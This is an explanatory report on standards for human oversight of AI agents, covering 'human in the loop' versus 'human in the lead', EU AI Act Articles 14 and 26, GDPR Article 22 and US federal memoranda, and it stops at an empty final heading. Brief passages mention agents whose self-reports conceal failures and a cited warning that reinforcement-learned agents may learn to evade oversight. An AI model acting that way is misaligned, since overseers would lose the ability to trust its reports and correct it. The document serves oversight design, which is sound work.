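# Standards for human oversight of AI: from "human in the loop" to "human in the lead"

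## What "human in the loop" and "human in the lead" mean

Human oversight of artificial intelligence (AI) means the arrangements that let people monitor an AI system, intervene in what it does, and override or stop it. Laws, technical standards and government contracts often require such arrangements, which have usually been called "human in the loop". As AI systems have begun to take long series of actions on their own, some executives and officials have turned to "human in the lead", meaning a person who sets the goals and limits and is responsible for the result but doesn't approve every step. Neither phrase has a settled meaning, which is a problem for officials who have to write one into a contract or judge whether a supplier has complied with it.

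### AI agents and the purpose of oversight

Most of the difficulty comes from AI agents, which are AI systems that plan and carry out a series of actions with software tools to reach a goal. The UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), describes agents as software that "can make decisions and operate cooperatively or independently" to meet objectives set in advance.

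In a hypothetical housing-benefit office, a manager asks an AI agent to update ten claims after a rent increase. For each claim, the agent opens the case file, looks up the new rent, recalculates the award, enters the figure in the payment system and emails the tenant. The agent may finish these fifty actions in a few minutes, and by then it has already changed ten people's payments. A chatbot would have given the manager only text, which an officer could read before acting on it.

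*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026), a position paper from the AI company Hugging Face and the research institute Data & Society, starts with why someone should supervise an agent while it runs. Agents can silently delete files, make private data public or carry out payments that nobody authorised, and some of these actions are costly or impossible to undo. Reading the finished output does not reliably reveal such errors, and testing beforehand cannot cover them all, which leaves supervision during the run. Testing is limited because the appeal of an agent is that it finds its own route to a goal, so nobody can list every possible sequence of actions in advance. Thorough tests of many-step behaviour also cost more than most organisations can pay.

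Human oversight does more than catch errors. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), a study of agents that operate a computer on someone's behalf, adds that a person can bring in context, preferences and expertise, and can adjust the work when requirements change midway. An officer in the housing office may know that one of the ten tenants is disputing the increase, which the agent can't know unless somebody has recorded it.

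### In the loop, on the loop, out of the loop

The "loop" is the cycle in which an automated system takes in information, selects an action and acts. The prepositions used with "the loop" describe a person's position relative to it. The overseer is the person whose job is to monitor, review or stop the system.

| Term | What the person does | In the housing office |
|---|---|---|
| Human in the loop | Must approve or decide each case or action before it takes effect | An officer confirms each new award before the agent enters it in the payment system |
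| Human on the loop | Monitors a system that acts by itself, and can intervene | An officer follows the updates on a screen and can halt them |
| Human out of the loop | Neither approves actions nor watches closely enough to intervene | The office learns of a wrong payment when a tenant complains |
| Human in command | Oversees the system's activity as a whole and decides whether, when and how to use it | The director lets the agent handle rent changes but keeps it away from fraud cases |
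| Human in the lead | Sets the goals, limits and delegation and answers for the outcome, without necessarily reviewing each action | The manager caps the change the agent may make alone, and answers for wrong payments |

Systems with no human in the loop are already common in some industries. *From data to decisioning* (Think Digital Partners, 2025) gives the example of real-time payment fraud detection, where software identifies suspect transactions almost entirely by itself because a person would be too slow.

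The High-Level Expert Group on AI, appointed by the European Commission, defined "human in command" in its *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (April 2019). It means the ability to oversee an AI system's overall activity, including its wider economic, social, legal and ethical effects, and to decide when and how to use the system in a particular situation. This includes deciding not to use the system, deciding how much discretion staff keep while using it, and being able to override its decisions. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) uses a recent variant, "human over the loop", for a person who sets objectives and reviews aggregate performance. That person is about as far from individual cases as someone "in command" or "in the lead".

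The strict sense of "human in the loop", that nothing takes effect until a person has approved it, is the useful one for a rule or a contract. Many writers use the term more loosely. The Commission's expert group required only the capability to intervene in every decision cycle, so an office could comply by providing a button for intervening, even if nobody ever pressed it. Mitchell and colleagues count people who give feedback, validate output, make decisions or label data. Under that definition, a supplier could truthfully advertise a human in the loop because contractors had labelled the training examples, even if nobody looks at any live cases.

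The same authors trace the loose use of "human in the loop" to three fields. In aviation, the human supervises an automated system and must prevent harm when it fails. In the debate over autonomous weapons, the human authorises consequential actions. In machine learning, the human supplies labels and corrections from which a model learns, as when chatbots are trained on people's ratings of their answers. A user who clicks "approve" in an agent's window may be doing all three jobs at once.

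The weapons debate also shows that the need for human oversight depends heavily on time and stakes. Axios, in *"Humans in the loop" make AI work, for now* (2025), quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as saying he had never heard anyone argue that AI should decide whether to launch nuclear weapons, or that it should not intercept incoming missiles when seconds count. Altman's hard case between these two was an aircraft approaching to bomb South Korea, with no time to consult a person and an AI system that is very sure but not certain.

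Any arrangement that relies on a person's attention is vulnerable to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny. People follow a system's suggestion even when it is wrong, and more readily when they see it before forming their own view. Expertise gives only partial protection. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* cites a 2020 experiment in which dermatologists became less accurate when an AI showed them a wrong answer. Mitchell and colleagues also describe "approval fatigue", in which users who face repeated permission requests stop paying close attention to what they approve. An organisation can measure this loss of scrutiny by placing known mistakes, called seeded errors, among real cases and calculating the detection rate, the share of wrong outputs that a reviewer identifies as wrong.

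### Where "human in the lead" came from

Criticism of the phrase "human in the loop" predates today's AI agents. In October 2022, Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI) announced a conference on reversing the phrase. Stanford HAI's *AI in the Loop* (2022) reports the faculty's complaint that practitioners say "human in the loop" of a model that runs with minimal human influence and occasionally consults a person. The faculty preferred "AI in the loop", in which people keep control and AI assists. Russ Altman, a professor of bioengineering and one of the hosts, wanted human control to be the default, with autonomous systems used "only rarely under special circumstances". *Employ a socio-technical approach to human-centred AI*, from Australia's national science agency, CSIRO, took up the argument and summarised it as "human in charge".

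"Human in the lead" reached a large audience at the World Economic Forum's meeting in Davos in January 2026. In *Davos 2026*, the Forum's own account, Hoang and McCallion (2026) quote Julie Sweet, chief executive of the consulting firm Accenture, as saying "human in the lead, not human in the loop". Business Chief's *Why Accenture CEO Julie Sweet Says AI Must be Human-Centric* recounts a conversation with the news site Axios in which Sweet wanted to drop the older narrative because "it's not inspiring people to be a human in the loop". That reason has little to do with oversight. The rest of the conversation covered growth, surplus managers and training for leaders, and contained no proposal about who should check an AI system's actions.

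Stanford's phrase and Sweet's sound alike but have different aims. Russ Altman was asking for less autonomy for AI. Sweet was describing companies whose leaders manage more technology and fewer people, and wanted a better story to tell the people who remain. Accenture also has a commercial interest in the phrase, since its business is helping companies adopt AI. It displays the quotation on its website, and Sweet repeated the line at a summit in India in February, according to Business Today's *AI Growth, Reinvention & Humans Must Lead The Future* (2026).

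By August the phrase had reached accountants. Boomer (2026), in *'Human in the lead' means redesigning firms*, called a human in the loop a "speed bump" and a human in the lead a "leadership model". Daniel Dines, head of the automation company UiPath, similarly told an audience in Dubai that people will have to steer AI and stay accountable for it (Dina, 2026, *'People will have to steer all this AI'*). Deakin University's *AI Principle* commits the Australian university to "human-led" decisions, with humans responsible for processes and outcomes. These statements express attitudes but don't specify what a reviewer should look for.

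### Official wording

No law, technical standard or government document appears to define or even use the phrase "human in the lead", though an isolated use in agency guidance would be easy to miss. A buyer who puts the phrase in a contract therefore has no official definition to rely on. Binding texts use older terms. Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires "human oversight" of high-risk systems. The Act also requires the makers of these systems to complete a conformity assessment, in which the maker or an outside body checks that a product meets a legal requirement or standard. *Co-opting or Centering the Human Worker in the Digital Age* (Khan, 2026) surveys US laws on the subject as "human-in-the-loop legislation".

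Some officials have expressed a similar idea in other words, and financial supervisors come closest to it. Alexander, in *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool*, reported in May 2026 that executives of the Bank of England and of the Financial Stability Board, an international body of financial authorities, thought it more important to retain overall accountability than to keep a human in the loop. Brown, a fellow of the UK Ministry of Justice's AI unit, wants systems that support human judgement and leave people responsible for decisions, and rejects the idea of inserting people into automated systems. Brown's *What Does a Human-Centric Approach to AI Mean* is a blog post and is not binding. The fourth principle of the Government Digital Service's *Artificial Intelligence Playbook for the UK Government* (2025), which is official guidance for UK departments, is "meaningful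 human control at the right stages", which implies that some stages will not have such control.

Broader appeals for human control multiplied in the autumn of 2026. By September, 20 countries and the European Union had backed a call for closer cooperation on advanced AI (El Khyat, *World leaders want AI to remain under human control*, 2026). In mid-November, two of the European Commission's advisory groups asked for "meaningful human oversight", and for stronger testing and safeguards where a system is highly autonomous or its effects are hard to reverse (DG Humana, *When advisers say AI must protect human agency*, 2026). Two weeks later, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, told a parliamentary committee that humans must always retain control over AI systems (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). These appeals are so broad that a supplier could cite any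 of them whether its staff approve every action or none.

### A demanding reading and a thin one

With no official definition, "human in the lead" can describe two very different offices.

On a demanding reading of "human in the lead", people choose the agent's goals, its limits and the conditions under which it must stop, and they have the means to enforce those choices. The housing manager decides that the agent may change an award by up to £20 a week. A larger change reaches an intervention point, a place in the workflow where the agent must pause for a human decision. The agent stops altogether if it cannot match a tenant to a tenancy. Its software account has no permission to exceed these limits, so they hold even if the agent misreads its instructions. The system records every action, and an officer on duty reads a sample and can cut off access. An automated monitor, which is an AI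 system or program that blocks or reports some of another AI system's actions, may do part of the watching. Nobody approves all fifty actions, but a visitor could test each of these arrangements in an afternoon.

On a minimal reading, "human in the lead" means only that there is someone to blame for what the agent does. The office lists the same manager in a register as the accountable owner and changes nothing else. The agent can still alter any award by any amount, and no one has opened the records.

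"Human in the loop" oversight can also be nominal, as when an officer clicks "approve" fifty times without reading. The UK's Joint Committee on Human Rights concluded that "the mere presence of a 'human in the loop' is not enough". *Human rights in the loop* (Crick, 2026) quotes the committee and explains its reasoning that a reviewer must be informed and independent enough to reach a view not simply shaped by the system's output. Crick, a scientific adviser in the British government writing in a personal capacity, adds that the reviewer also needs permission and practical power to act on that view in the time available. Without these, having a person in the loop can hide the fact that the organisation has in effect handed the decision to the machine. The same conditions apply to a person in the lead.

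### The case for changing the phrase

Approving every action does not scale. If an officer needs one minute to check each of the agent's fifty actions, the review takes fifty minutes, and the agent saves little or no time over updating the claims by hand. An agency that runs a hundred such jobs a day would need over eighty hours of review daily, which is full-time work for about eleven people. The Commission's expert group wrote in 2019, before today's agents existed, that human intervention in every decision cycle "in many cases is neither possible nor desirable".

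Organisations under that pressure tend to keep the approval step but stop scrutinising what they approve. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* rates "in the loop" as the strongest and slowest position for a person, and notes that it decays into rubber-stamping when the volume of work is high. The approvals then do further harm by reassuring outsiders. SD Times' *People don't belong in the loop, they belong at the center* describes companies that repeat "human in the loop" to regulators, auditors and risk teams to signal that a responsible person can step in. An auditor would learn more from an honest statement that nobody reviews individual actions and a description of the limits placed on the agent.

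Nearly all the practitioners interviewed for *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026) called human in the loop the current default, and many expected a move to human on the loop. One participant, speaking about the energy industry, wanted people in the loop at the start, then a gradual release as confidence in the system grows. The interviews are evidence of where industry is heading, but they don't establish whether oversight will still work after that move. "Confidence" may mean measured results or merely a long time without a noticed accident.

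### The case against

Critics of required approvals tend to overlook that an outsider can check for them. An inspector can find out whether the payment system held the new award until an officer confirmed it, and the record shows who confirmed it, when, and after how many seconds. If an organisation drops the approval and only says that its people are in the lead, without putting anything else in place, the inspector has less to examine than before.

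Overseeing an agent from a distance also has drawbacks. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* observes that a person over the loop sees individual harm late. If the housing agent handles ten thousand claims correctly and ten wrongly, the monthly figures look excellent even though ten tenants are short of rent. Relying on the agent's own reports makes this worse, since they sometimes conceal failures. A person who leads from summaries therefore needs the underlying record of the agent's actions, and somebody has to read it.

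The people who are supposed to lead may also lose the ability to do so. Mitchell and colleagues base their argument on what the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called the "irony of automation" in 1983: the more a system does, the more its operators' skill and awareness fade, so they are least ready in the rare case that needs them. A manager who has not calculated an award for three years will struggle to set a sensible limit on the agent, or to notice that an old limit has become wrong. Mitchell and colleagues rely on the same evidence of fatigue and inattention as supporters of "human in the lead", but propose a different remedy. They want fewer and better-placed approvals, firm bounds on what an agent may do without one, regular practice at the task without AI, and planted errors to test whether reviewers are still paying attention.

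Their remedy fits the evidence better than replacing the phrase altogether. No one can approve all fifty actions, and we should stop pretending that anyone does, but that is no reason to stop approving the two or three that could leave a tenant without money. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* sets out a similar design, with people over the loop to authorise the system, on the loop to monitor it, and in the loop above a certain value or where the people affected are vulnerable. In some fields the law already settles the question. One participant in *Generative AI for trustworthy systems*, who worked in defence surveillance, was subject to a national law that requires human responsibility for lethal decisions. This rules out a merely supervisory role, however capable the system becomes.

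### Five questions

*Human in the loop in AI risk management*, an article from the privacy professionals' association IAPP, warns that a requirement for a human in the loop will fail unless someone defines the loop, the human's purpose and the right person for the job. "Human in the lead" needs at least as much definition. The following questions make either phrase possible to check. An organisation that can answer only the last one has the thin version.

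1. Who starts the work? The answer names the people, schedules or other systems that may set the agent going, and the goal and limits that they must give it. In the housing office, the log should show no run that began in any other way.

2. Who approves what? The answer lists the actions that wait for a person, with thresholds such as the £20 change, and explains whether the software enforces the wait or merely instructs the agent to ask. "Nobody approves anything" is an acceptable answer to the question, if not always an acceptable arrangement.

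3. Who sees what? An overseer may see each action as it happens, a complete record the next morning, or a summary that the agent wrote about itself. These support very different claims. It also matters whether the overseer has the time and knowledge to tell a bad action from an unusual one.

4. Who can stop it? The answer gives a role, the hours when someone fills that role, the permission that person holds, and the time from decision to standstill. For the housing agent it should also cover the half-finished claims, where the payment has changed but the tenant has had no email.

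5. Who answers for it? The answer names a person with enough authority to change the limits or withdraw the agent, and tells the tenant with the wrong award where to object and who has the power to put it right.

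## Establishing which oversight rules apply

The five questions describe an oversight arrangement but don't determine whether an organisation must have one. That depends on where the organisation uses its AI system, what it uses it for, and when it started. Laws, standards and certificates also differ in legal force, though suppliers tend to list them together as if they were interchangeable.

### Laws, standards, guidance and certificates

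A law binds everyone within its scope, and a court or regulator can enforce it. A technical standard is a specification from a standards body, such as ISO and IEC internationally or CEN in Europe, and is voluntary unless a law or contract requires it. Guidance explains how its issuer interprets a rule or would like people to work. A certificate is an assessor's statement that a product or organisation met the requirements of a named document when it was audited, so its value depends on the quality of both the document and the audit.

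Some documents have more force than their names suggest. Under the EU AI Act, a product that follows a "harmonised" standard, one the European Commission has formally recognised for this purpose, is presumed to meet the legal requirements the standard covers. In the US, federal agencies have to follow a memorandum from the White House budget office even though it isn't a statute.

To find which rules apply to a particular use, it helps to look at what the system does before asking what kind of technology it is. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) advises makers of agents to begin with an inventory of the agent's external actions, its data flows, the systems it connects to and the people it affects. Suppose the housing-benefit office is in Rotterdam (the AI Act wouldn't normally apply to a British council). The Act's Annex III lists high-risk uses, including systems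 public authorities use to evaluate who is eligible for essential benefits. An agent that recalculates awards is close enough to this that the office should assume the Act covers it. The supplier is then the "provider", who puts the system on the market, and the office is the "deployer", who uses it. Since the agent handles personal data, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies too, and the contract may add standards that aren't legally required.

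The Act has an exception for Annex III systems that perform only a narrow procedural or preparatory task and don't materially influence the decision. The provider must document its assessment that the exception applies, and a system that profiles people doesn't qualify. Many organisations would have trouble producing this document. IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss* observes that most teams have opinions about whether their system is high-risk, but few have a written, approved decision.

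### What Article 14 asks of the system

The European Commission's *Article 14* gives the consolidated text of the Act's main oversight rule. Providers must design high-risk systems so that people can effectively oversee them while they are in use. The article lists five things the system must enable its overseers to do, "as appropriate and proportionate".

Under item (a), overseers must be able to understand the system's relevant capacities and limitations and monitor its operation, including for anomalies and unexpected performance. In Rotterdam, the supplier might know that its agent misreads leases with two rent figures. An inspector can check whether the instructions disclose this, and then ask an officer on duty what the agent tends to get wrong.

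Item (b), on automation bias, is weaker than its reputation suggests. It requires only that overseers be able "to remain aware" of the bias and includes no measure of whether they resist it. A supplier could arguably comply by putting a warning on the screen, but an officer who reads that warning every day may still accept a wrong award.

Under item (c), overseers must be able to interpret the output correctly, using the available interpretation tools. If the agent marks a claim "90% confident", the officer needs to know whether the figure refers to the rent, the tenant's identity or the whole calculation. Showing several officers the same screen and asking them what the figure means would reveal whether they understand it.

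Item (d) requires that the overseer be able, in any particular situation, to decide not to use the system, or to disregard, override or reverse its output. A recommendation on a screen is easy to reverse. But an agent may have made a payment that the tenant has already spent, or sent an email that the tenant has already read. Reversal then requires a second action, which somebody has to design in advance.

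Item (e) requires a "stop" button or similar procedure that brings the system to a halt "in a safe state". Cutting the housing agent's power halfway through a claim could leave a payment changed with no letter to explain it. A provider therefore has to define a safe state before anyone can test for it.

None of these items requires a person to approve an action before it takes effect. Article 14 requires a human in the loop in this strict sense only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising a face in a crowd. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it, except in policing, migration, border control and asylum where the law considers this disproportionate. For everything else, the oversight must match the system's risks, autonomy and context. The provider may build the measures into the system or specify them for the deployer to carry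 out, so a deployer should ask the provider which measures it is expected to perform. Otherwise each may assume that the other is overseeing the system.

Agents fit this scheme awkwardly. The Act doesn't define them, though Nannini and colleagues show that an agent meets every element of its definition of an AI system. They warn that an agent trained by reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards, may learn to evade oversight. They also conclude that a high-risk agent whose behaviour drifts in ways nobody can trace cannot currently meet the Act's requirements. No court has tested this conclusion, which rests on their reading of the text, and as of early 2026 the Commission's AI Office had published no guidance specifically on agents.

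### Competent overseers under Article 26

Article 14 is mostly about the product. The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to assign oversight to people who have "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support".

According to IAPP, teams asked for evidence of this tend to point to an organisational chart, which shows only that someone holds a post. An officer who can calculate an award without the agent would demonstrate competence. A training record gives the date and content of a course. An inspector could check authority by looking for a written power to stop the agent and for occasions when an officer used it and management let the decision stand. Support mostly means time, and dividing an officer's hours by the number of cases gives a first estimate of whether there is enough. Article 26 sets no minimum for any of these and leaves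 deployers free to organise their own resources.

Other parts of the article are easier to check. Deployers must monitor the system, suspend it when they have reason to think it presents a risk, and inform the provider and the authorities. They must tell people when a high-risk system makes or helps to make decisions about them. A public authority may not use a high-risk system that should be registered in the EU's database but isn't. Deployers must keep the automatic logs they control for at least six months. An office that pays benefits should keep them longer, because a tenant who discovers a wrong award after eight months may otherwise find that the office has lawfully deleted the record of how it happened.

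### When the European duties begin

Articles 14 and 26 are not yet binding. They were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them a few days beforehand, mainly because the standards and national authorities needed to apply them were late. They now apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in the regulated products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices.

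Systems already on the market by those dates are exempt until their design changes significantly. If a system is intended for public authorities, its providers and deployers must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. The exemption depends on when the first unit of a given type and model reached the market. A city that buys an established benefits system in early 2029 could therefore receive one whose maker has never had to meet Article 14, while a competing product launched in 2028 would have to comply from the start. The exemption is harder to apply to agents, because suppliers often replace the underlying AI model. Buyers should get the supplier's written view on whether such a replacement counts as a significant change.

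Providers and deployers already have a related duty, in force since February 2025, to attend to their staff's "AI literacy". The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives August 2026 as the start of enforcement. The 2026 amendments softened the duty, so organisations must now take measures to support literacy but need not guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level.

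When the high-risk rules begin, most providers will do their own conformity assessment, which the Act calls internal control. The alternative is assessment by a notified body, an outside assessor that a government has designated. Among the Annex III uses, only biometric systems can currently involve a notified body. The maker of an agent that decides on benefits or ranks job applicants will declare its own compliance, and an outsider may look at the evidence only if a national market surveillance authority later asks for it. The amended Act mentions "Agentic AI", but in a list of codes for the technologies that a notified body is competent to assess.

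### Decisions based solely on automated processing

The GDPR has been in force since 2018, so its protections don't depend on the AI Act's timetable. Article 22 gives people in Europe the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects or affects them in a similarly significant way. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or made with the person's explicit consent. In the contract and consent cases, the organisation must still let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. A law that authorises such decisions must contain suitable safeguards. Nannini and colleagues list Article 22 among the rules that apply when a recruitment agent screens and ranks applicants.

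The GDPR restricts decisions based "solely" on automated processing, which gives organisations a reason to add a person to the process. Under guidelines from Europe's data protection authorities, token involvement does not count, and the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice went further in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, holding that a credit score can itself be the automated decision when a lender draws strongly on it, even though the lender formally makes the choice.

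An office that relies on human review to keep its decisions outside Article 22 should therefore be able to show what the reviewer consulted besides the machine's output, and how often the reviewer departed from it. If the reviewer never departed from it in a thousand cases, the review needs a closer look, although the system may have been right every time. Britain has replaced its version of the article, and the test there is now whether the decision had "meaningful human involvement". In November 2025 the Commission proposed rewording the EU version, so anyone relying on it should check the current text.

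### Standards on oversight

A standard intended to fill in what Article 14 leaves open, such as how to show that overseers can interpret an output, is still a draft. European standards bodies first planned to cover logging, transparency and human oversight in a single document, prEN 18229-1, but CEN's *AI trustworthiness framework* now lists that part as covering logging alone. Oversight has moved to a separate part, prEN 18229-3. DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), from the German standards institute, records that the draft was published on 7 August 2026 and was open for public comment in Germany until 7 October. The draft contains terminology, concepts, requirements and guidance. DIN describes it as primarily for organisations that place AI systems on the market or put them into service, so an office that only uses an agent is not its main audience. Following a draft gives no presumption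 of conformity, and the finished standard would give one only if the Commission recognised it.

The international counterpart is ISO/IEC 42105, *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Guidance for human oversight of AI systems* (2025). It covers human control and monitoring of AI systems, is meant for all types of organisation, and extends an earlier specification on how to keep AI systems controllable. The draft went to national bodies for voting and comment in November 2025, and the German comment period ended in February 2026. Even the final version would be a poor basis for a certificate, because it offers guidance and not requirements. A contract can still use its terms if it names the edition.

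In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) launched its AI Agent Standards Initiative in February 2026 to promote standards for agents' security, identity and ability to work together. The initiative is a programme of work, so a supplier's claim to comply with it is meaningless. NIST's standards are voluntary unless a law, order or contract adopts them. Nannini and colleagues also quote a report by The Future Society, a policy organisation, which concluded that the European standards "will likely fail to fully address risks from agents".

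### What a management-system certificate leaves out

Buyers can already ask for a certificate against one finished standard, ISO/IEC 42001, *Information technology* (2023). It sets requirements for an AI management system, which means the policies, responsibilities, risk assessments, records and reviews an organisation uses to govern its AI. European bodies adopted the standard in 2026, so its title can now begin with "EN", but that doesn't make it a harmonised standard under the AI Act.

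An auditor for such a certificate examines how the organisation runs. If the supplier of the Rotterdam agent is certified, the auditor may have found a policy on human oversight, a named owner, a training plan and minutes showing that managers review incidents. These are worth having, but the supplier's certificate doesn't cover the city's staff, including the officer who approves awards.

Certifying the city as well would leave a similar gap. The audit would establish that the office has a procedure for training its officers and follows it. But an officer could complete every course, sign every form and still approve nine out of ten wrong awards, and the audit would not reveal this because it does not require testing officers on wrong awards. The missing evidence is the rate at which a particular group of reviewers detects a particular kind of error at their normal workload. That evidence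 goes out of date when the agent, the screen or the staff change, whereas an organisation's management system can stay much the same for years.

The same bias towards process appears in research on how to verify compliance with the AI Act. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen et al., 2025) translates the Act's requirements into concrete checks and classifies each as a control, which examines processes and safeguards, or a test, which measures behaviour. For technical robustness it lists several tests, including stress testing and simulated attacks. For human oversight it lists seven checks, including manual override, supervisory control and audit trails, and all seven are controls. The mapping is not meant to be exhaustive, but an assessor who followed it could complete the oversight section without measuring whether overseers notice mistakes.

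### "High-impact" AI in US federal agencies

American federal agencies work under *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*, a memorandum that the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued in April 2025 as M-25-21. Its oversight duties apply only to "high-impact" AI, whose output serves as "a principal basis" for decisions or actions with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on matters such as civil rights, safety, or access to employment and public services. It lists uses that are presumed to be high-impact, including decisions on continued eligibility for benefits and the screening of applicants for federal jobs. It doesn't cover national security systems, and its high-impact rules don't apply to the intelligence agencies.

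For high-impact uses, an agency must follow seven minimum practices:

- test the system before deployment, in a way that reflects expected real-world outcomes
- complete an impact assessment, with comments from a reviewer who took no part in development and a signature from the official who accepts the risk
- monitor performance and harmful effects, with periodic human review
- train and assess the people who operate the system
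- ensure "human oversight, intervention, and accountability suitable for high-impact use cases", with a fail-safe where practicable
- give affected people a timely human review and a chance to appeal, where appropriate
- take feedback from users and the public

The practice that explicitly mentions human oversight is the vaguest of the seven, because "suitable" is open to wide interpretation. An inspector can check the others more easily by asking for the test results, the signed assessment and the record of appeals. Agencies had until April 2026 to document that they follow the practices, and must stop using any high-impact system that doesn't comply. An agency's chief AI officer can exempt a small, time-limited pilot, or waive a practice if following it would increase overall risk or unacceptably impede critical operations. Agencies must publish a summary of each waiver. A separate memorandum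 covers purchasing.

### How a hiring tool leaves the category

All seven practices depend on the classification, which the agency makes itself. The memo *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process* (Kupor, 2026) shows how important that classification is. Scott Kupor directs the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the federal government's human resources agency, and sent it to all agencies on 27 August to encourage them to use AI in hiring.

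M-25-21 presumes that a tool that reads résumés and summarises how each applicant measures up to the minimum qualifications is high-impact, because it screens people for federal jobs. Kupor thinks such a tool generally isn't high-impact if an official independently reviews the underlying documents and decides on that basis, since the official's own judgement then justifies the decision. The agency records this in writing for its chief AI officer, for which it can use model wording from the memo, and the seven practices no longer apply. FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use* (2026) lists pre-deployment testing, impact assessments and monitoring for harmful effects among the duties this removes.

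In the memo, Kupor doesn't treat a reviewer's presence as enough: "The inquiry is functional, not formal." If officials in practice ratify the AI's output without looking at the record, the agency must treat the use as high-impact. The same applies if an official's reasons for rejecting someone merely restate the AI's reasons without checking them against the application. Even when a use has a lower classification, agencies must verify that AI-assisted steps apply veterans' preference correctly and are accessible to people with disabilities, keep each hiring action auditable, and give applicants a way to have an adverse eligibility decision reconsidered.

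OPM's case for the memo is that uncertainty was doing too much harm. Its *Hey Siri, Hire a Federal Employee* puts the average time to hire at 87 days and argues that many staff "freeze" without clear policy. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, told FedScoop that clearer instructions were generally a positive step, but objected that a tool can strongly influence who gets hired and still not be covered by the safeguards.

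That objection is right, and the workload strengthens it. If 2,000 people apply and reading a full application takes ten minutes, independent review takes over 330 hours, which is the labour the tool was supposed to save. The official will be tempted to read the summary and glance at the rest. Kupor's conditions forbid this, but the practices most likely to expose it, such as assessing operators and monitoring the system in use, no longer apply. The conditions do call for sampling to check the AI's accuracy, and OPM plans to cover AI-assisted steps in its existing oversight of agencies' hiring. Neither establishes whether the official would have caught an error. To defend a lower classification, an agency could have a second official decide a sample of cases without seeing the AI's summary, then compare the two officials' decisions.

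### Sorting the requirements by what they demand

Some of these rules require a person to be present, while others require a system capability, an organisational process or a result. Each type of requirement calls for different evidence.

| What it demands | Requirement | Evidence of compliance | Who assesses it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person's presence | Two people confirm a remote biometric match (AI Act, Article 14) | Two separate confirmations, timed before any action | Deployer; market surveillance authority |
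| A person's presence | Human intervention in significant automated decisions (GDPR, Article 22) | Case files showing what the reviewer consulted and changed | Data protection authority; courts |
| A capability of the system | Overseers can understand, interpret, override and stop it (AI Act, Article 14) | Demonstration on the live system by the staff who use it | Provider, or a notified body for some biometric systems and regulated products |
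| A capability of the system | Fail-safe where practicable (M-25-21) | A forced failure that ends without significant harm | The agency |
| An organisational process | Competent, trained, authorised and supported overseers (AI Act, Article 26) | Skills checks, training records, written powers, staffing hours | Deployer; market surveillance authority |
| An organisational process | Impact assessment, operator training and appeals (M-25-21) | Signed assessment, training results, appeal outcomes | The agency, with an internal independent reviewer; OMB on request |
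| An organisational process | AI management system (ISO/IEC 42001) | Policies, records, internal audits | Private certification body |
| A result | Oversight is effective and aims to prevent or minimise risks (AI Act, Article 14) | Detection rates and harm records, though the Act sets no threshold | Provider; market surveillance authority |
| A result | Testing against expected real-world outcomes (M-25-21) | Error rates from realistic trials of the system | The agency |

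An outsider can check in a day whether the requirements for presence and capability are met, using logs and a demonstration. Process requirements produce the most paperwork and are the easiest to satisfy without changing what happens to a tenant or a job applicant. Measuring results would be the best way to tell whether oversight works, but none of these rules sets a minimum rate at which reviewers must catch errors. Article 14 comes closest with the phrase "effectively overseen", which would allow an authority to ask a provider for such a rate but would not require the provider to have one ready.

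### Capacity as a legal duty

When someone injured by an AI system sues, courts could demand more than regulators do. In *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence*, Htin proposes that American negligence law should require a capacity to oversee, and that a person's mere presence should not count as reasonable care.

The argument uses the Learned Hand formula, a test that courts often apply to decide whether someone took reasonable care. A party is negligent if it omitted a precaution whose burden (B) is less than the probability of the harm (P) times the size of the loss (L), or B < P × L. Suppose a lender could spend $40,000 a year on having reviewers record their own view before they see the AI's. If this removes a 5% yearly chance of a $2 million loss, the expected saving is $100,000 a year, so omitting the precaution is negligent.

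Htin argues that a court has no sensible figure to enter for B when a hospital buys an AI system because it detects tumours that no doctor can see, since the doctor cannot verify each finding. Blame then tends to fall on whoever was nearest. After a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, prosecutors charged the safety driver with negligent homicide, while the company reached a civil settlement with the family.

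The proposed remedy replaces the vague burden with duties that a court can check. Deployers would have to design the work around human limits, for example by making judges write down their reasons before seeing a risk score, alerting reviewers when the system faces an unfamiliar kind of case, and training them on its failures. Developers would have to show that their systems are robust enough for someone to oversee. If they could not, an unexplained harm would count against them. Both deployers and developers would have to monitor systems in use and report failures.

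This is a better target than presence, and the deployer's duties match what is known about automation bias. But Htin would also let a developer rebut the presumption of negligence by showing that it had followed a recognised framework, such as ISO/IEC 42001. This has the same problem as certificates, because a developer can follow the standard and still sell a system whose errors its customers' reviewers never catch. A court that wanted proof of the reviewers' capacity would do better to ask how many planted errors they had found.

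## Deciding which actions need a person

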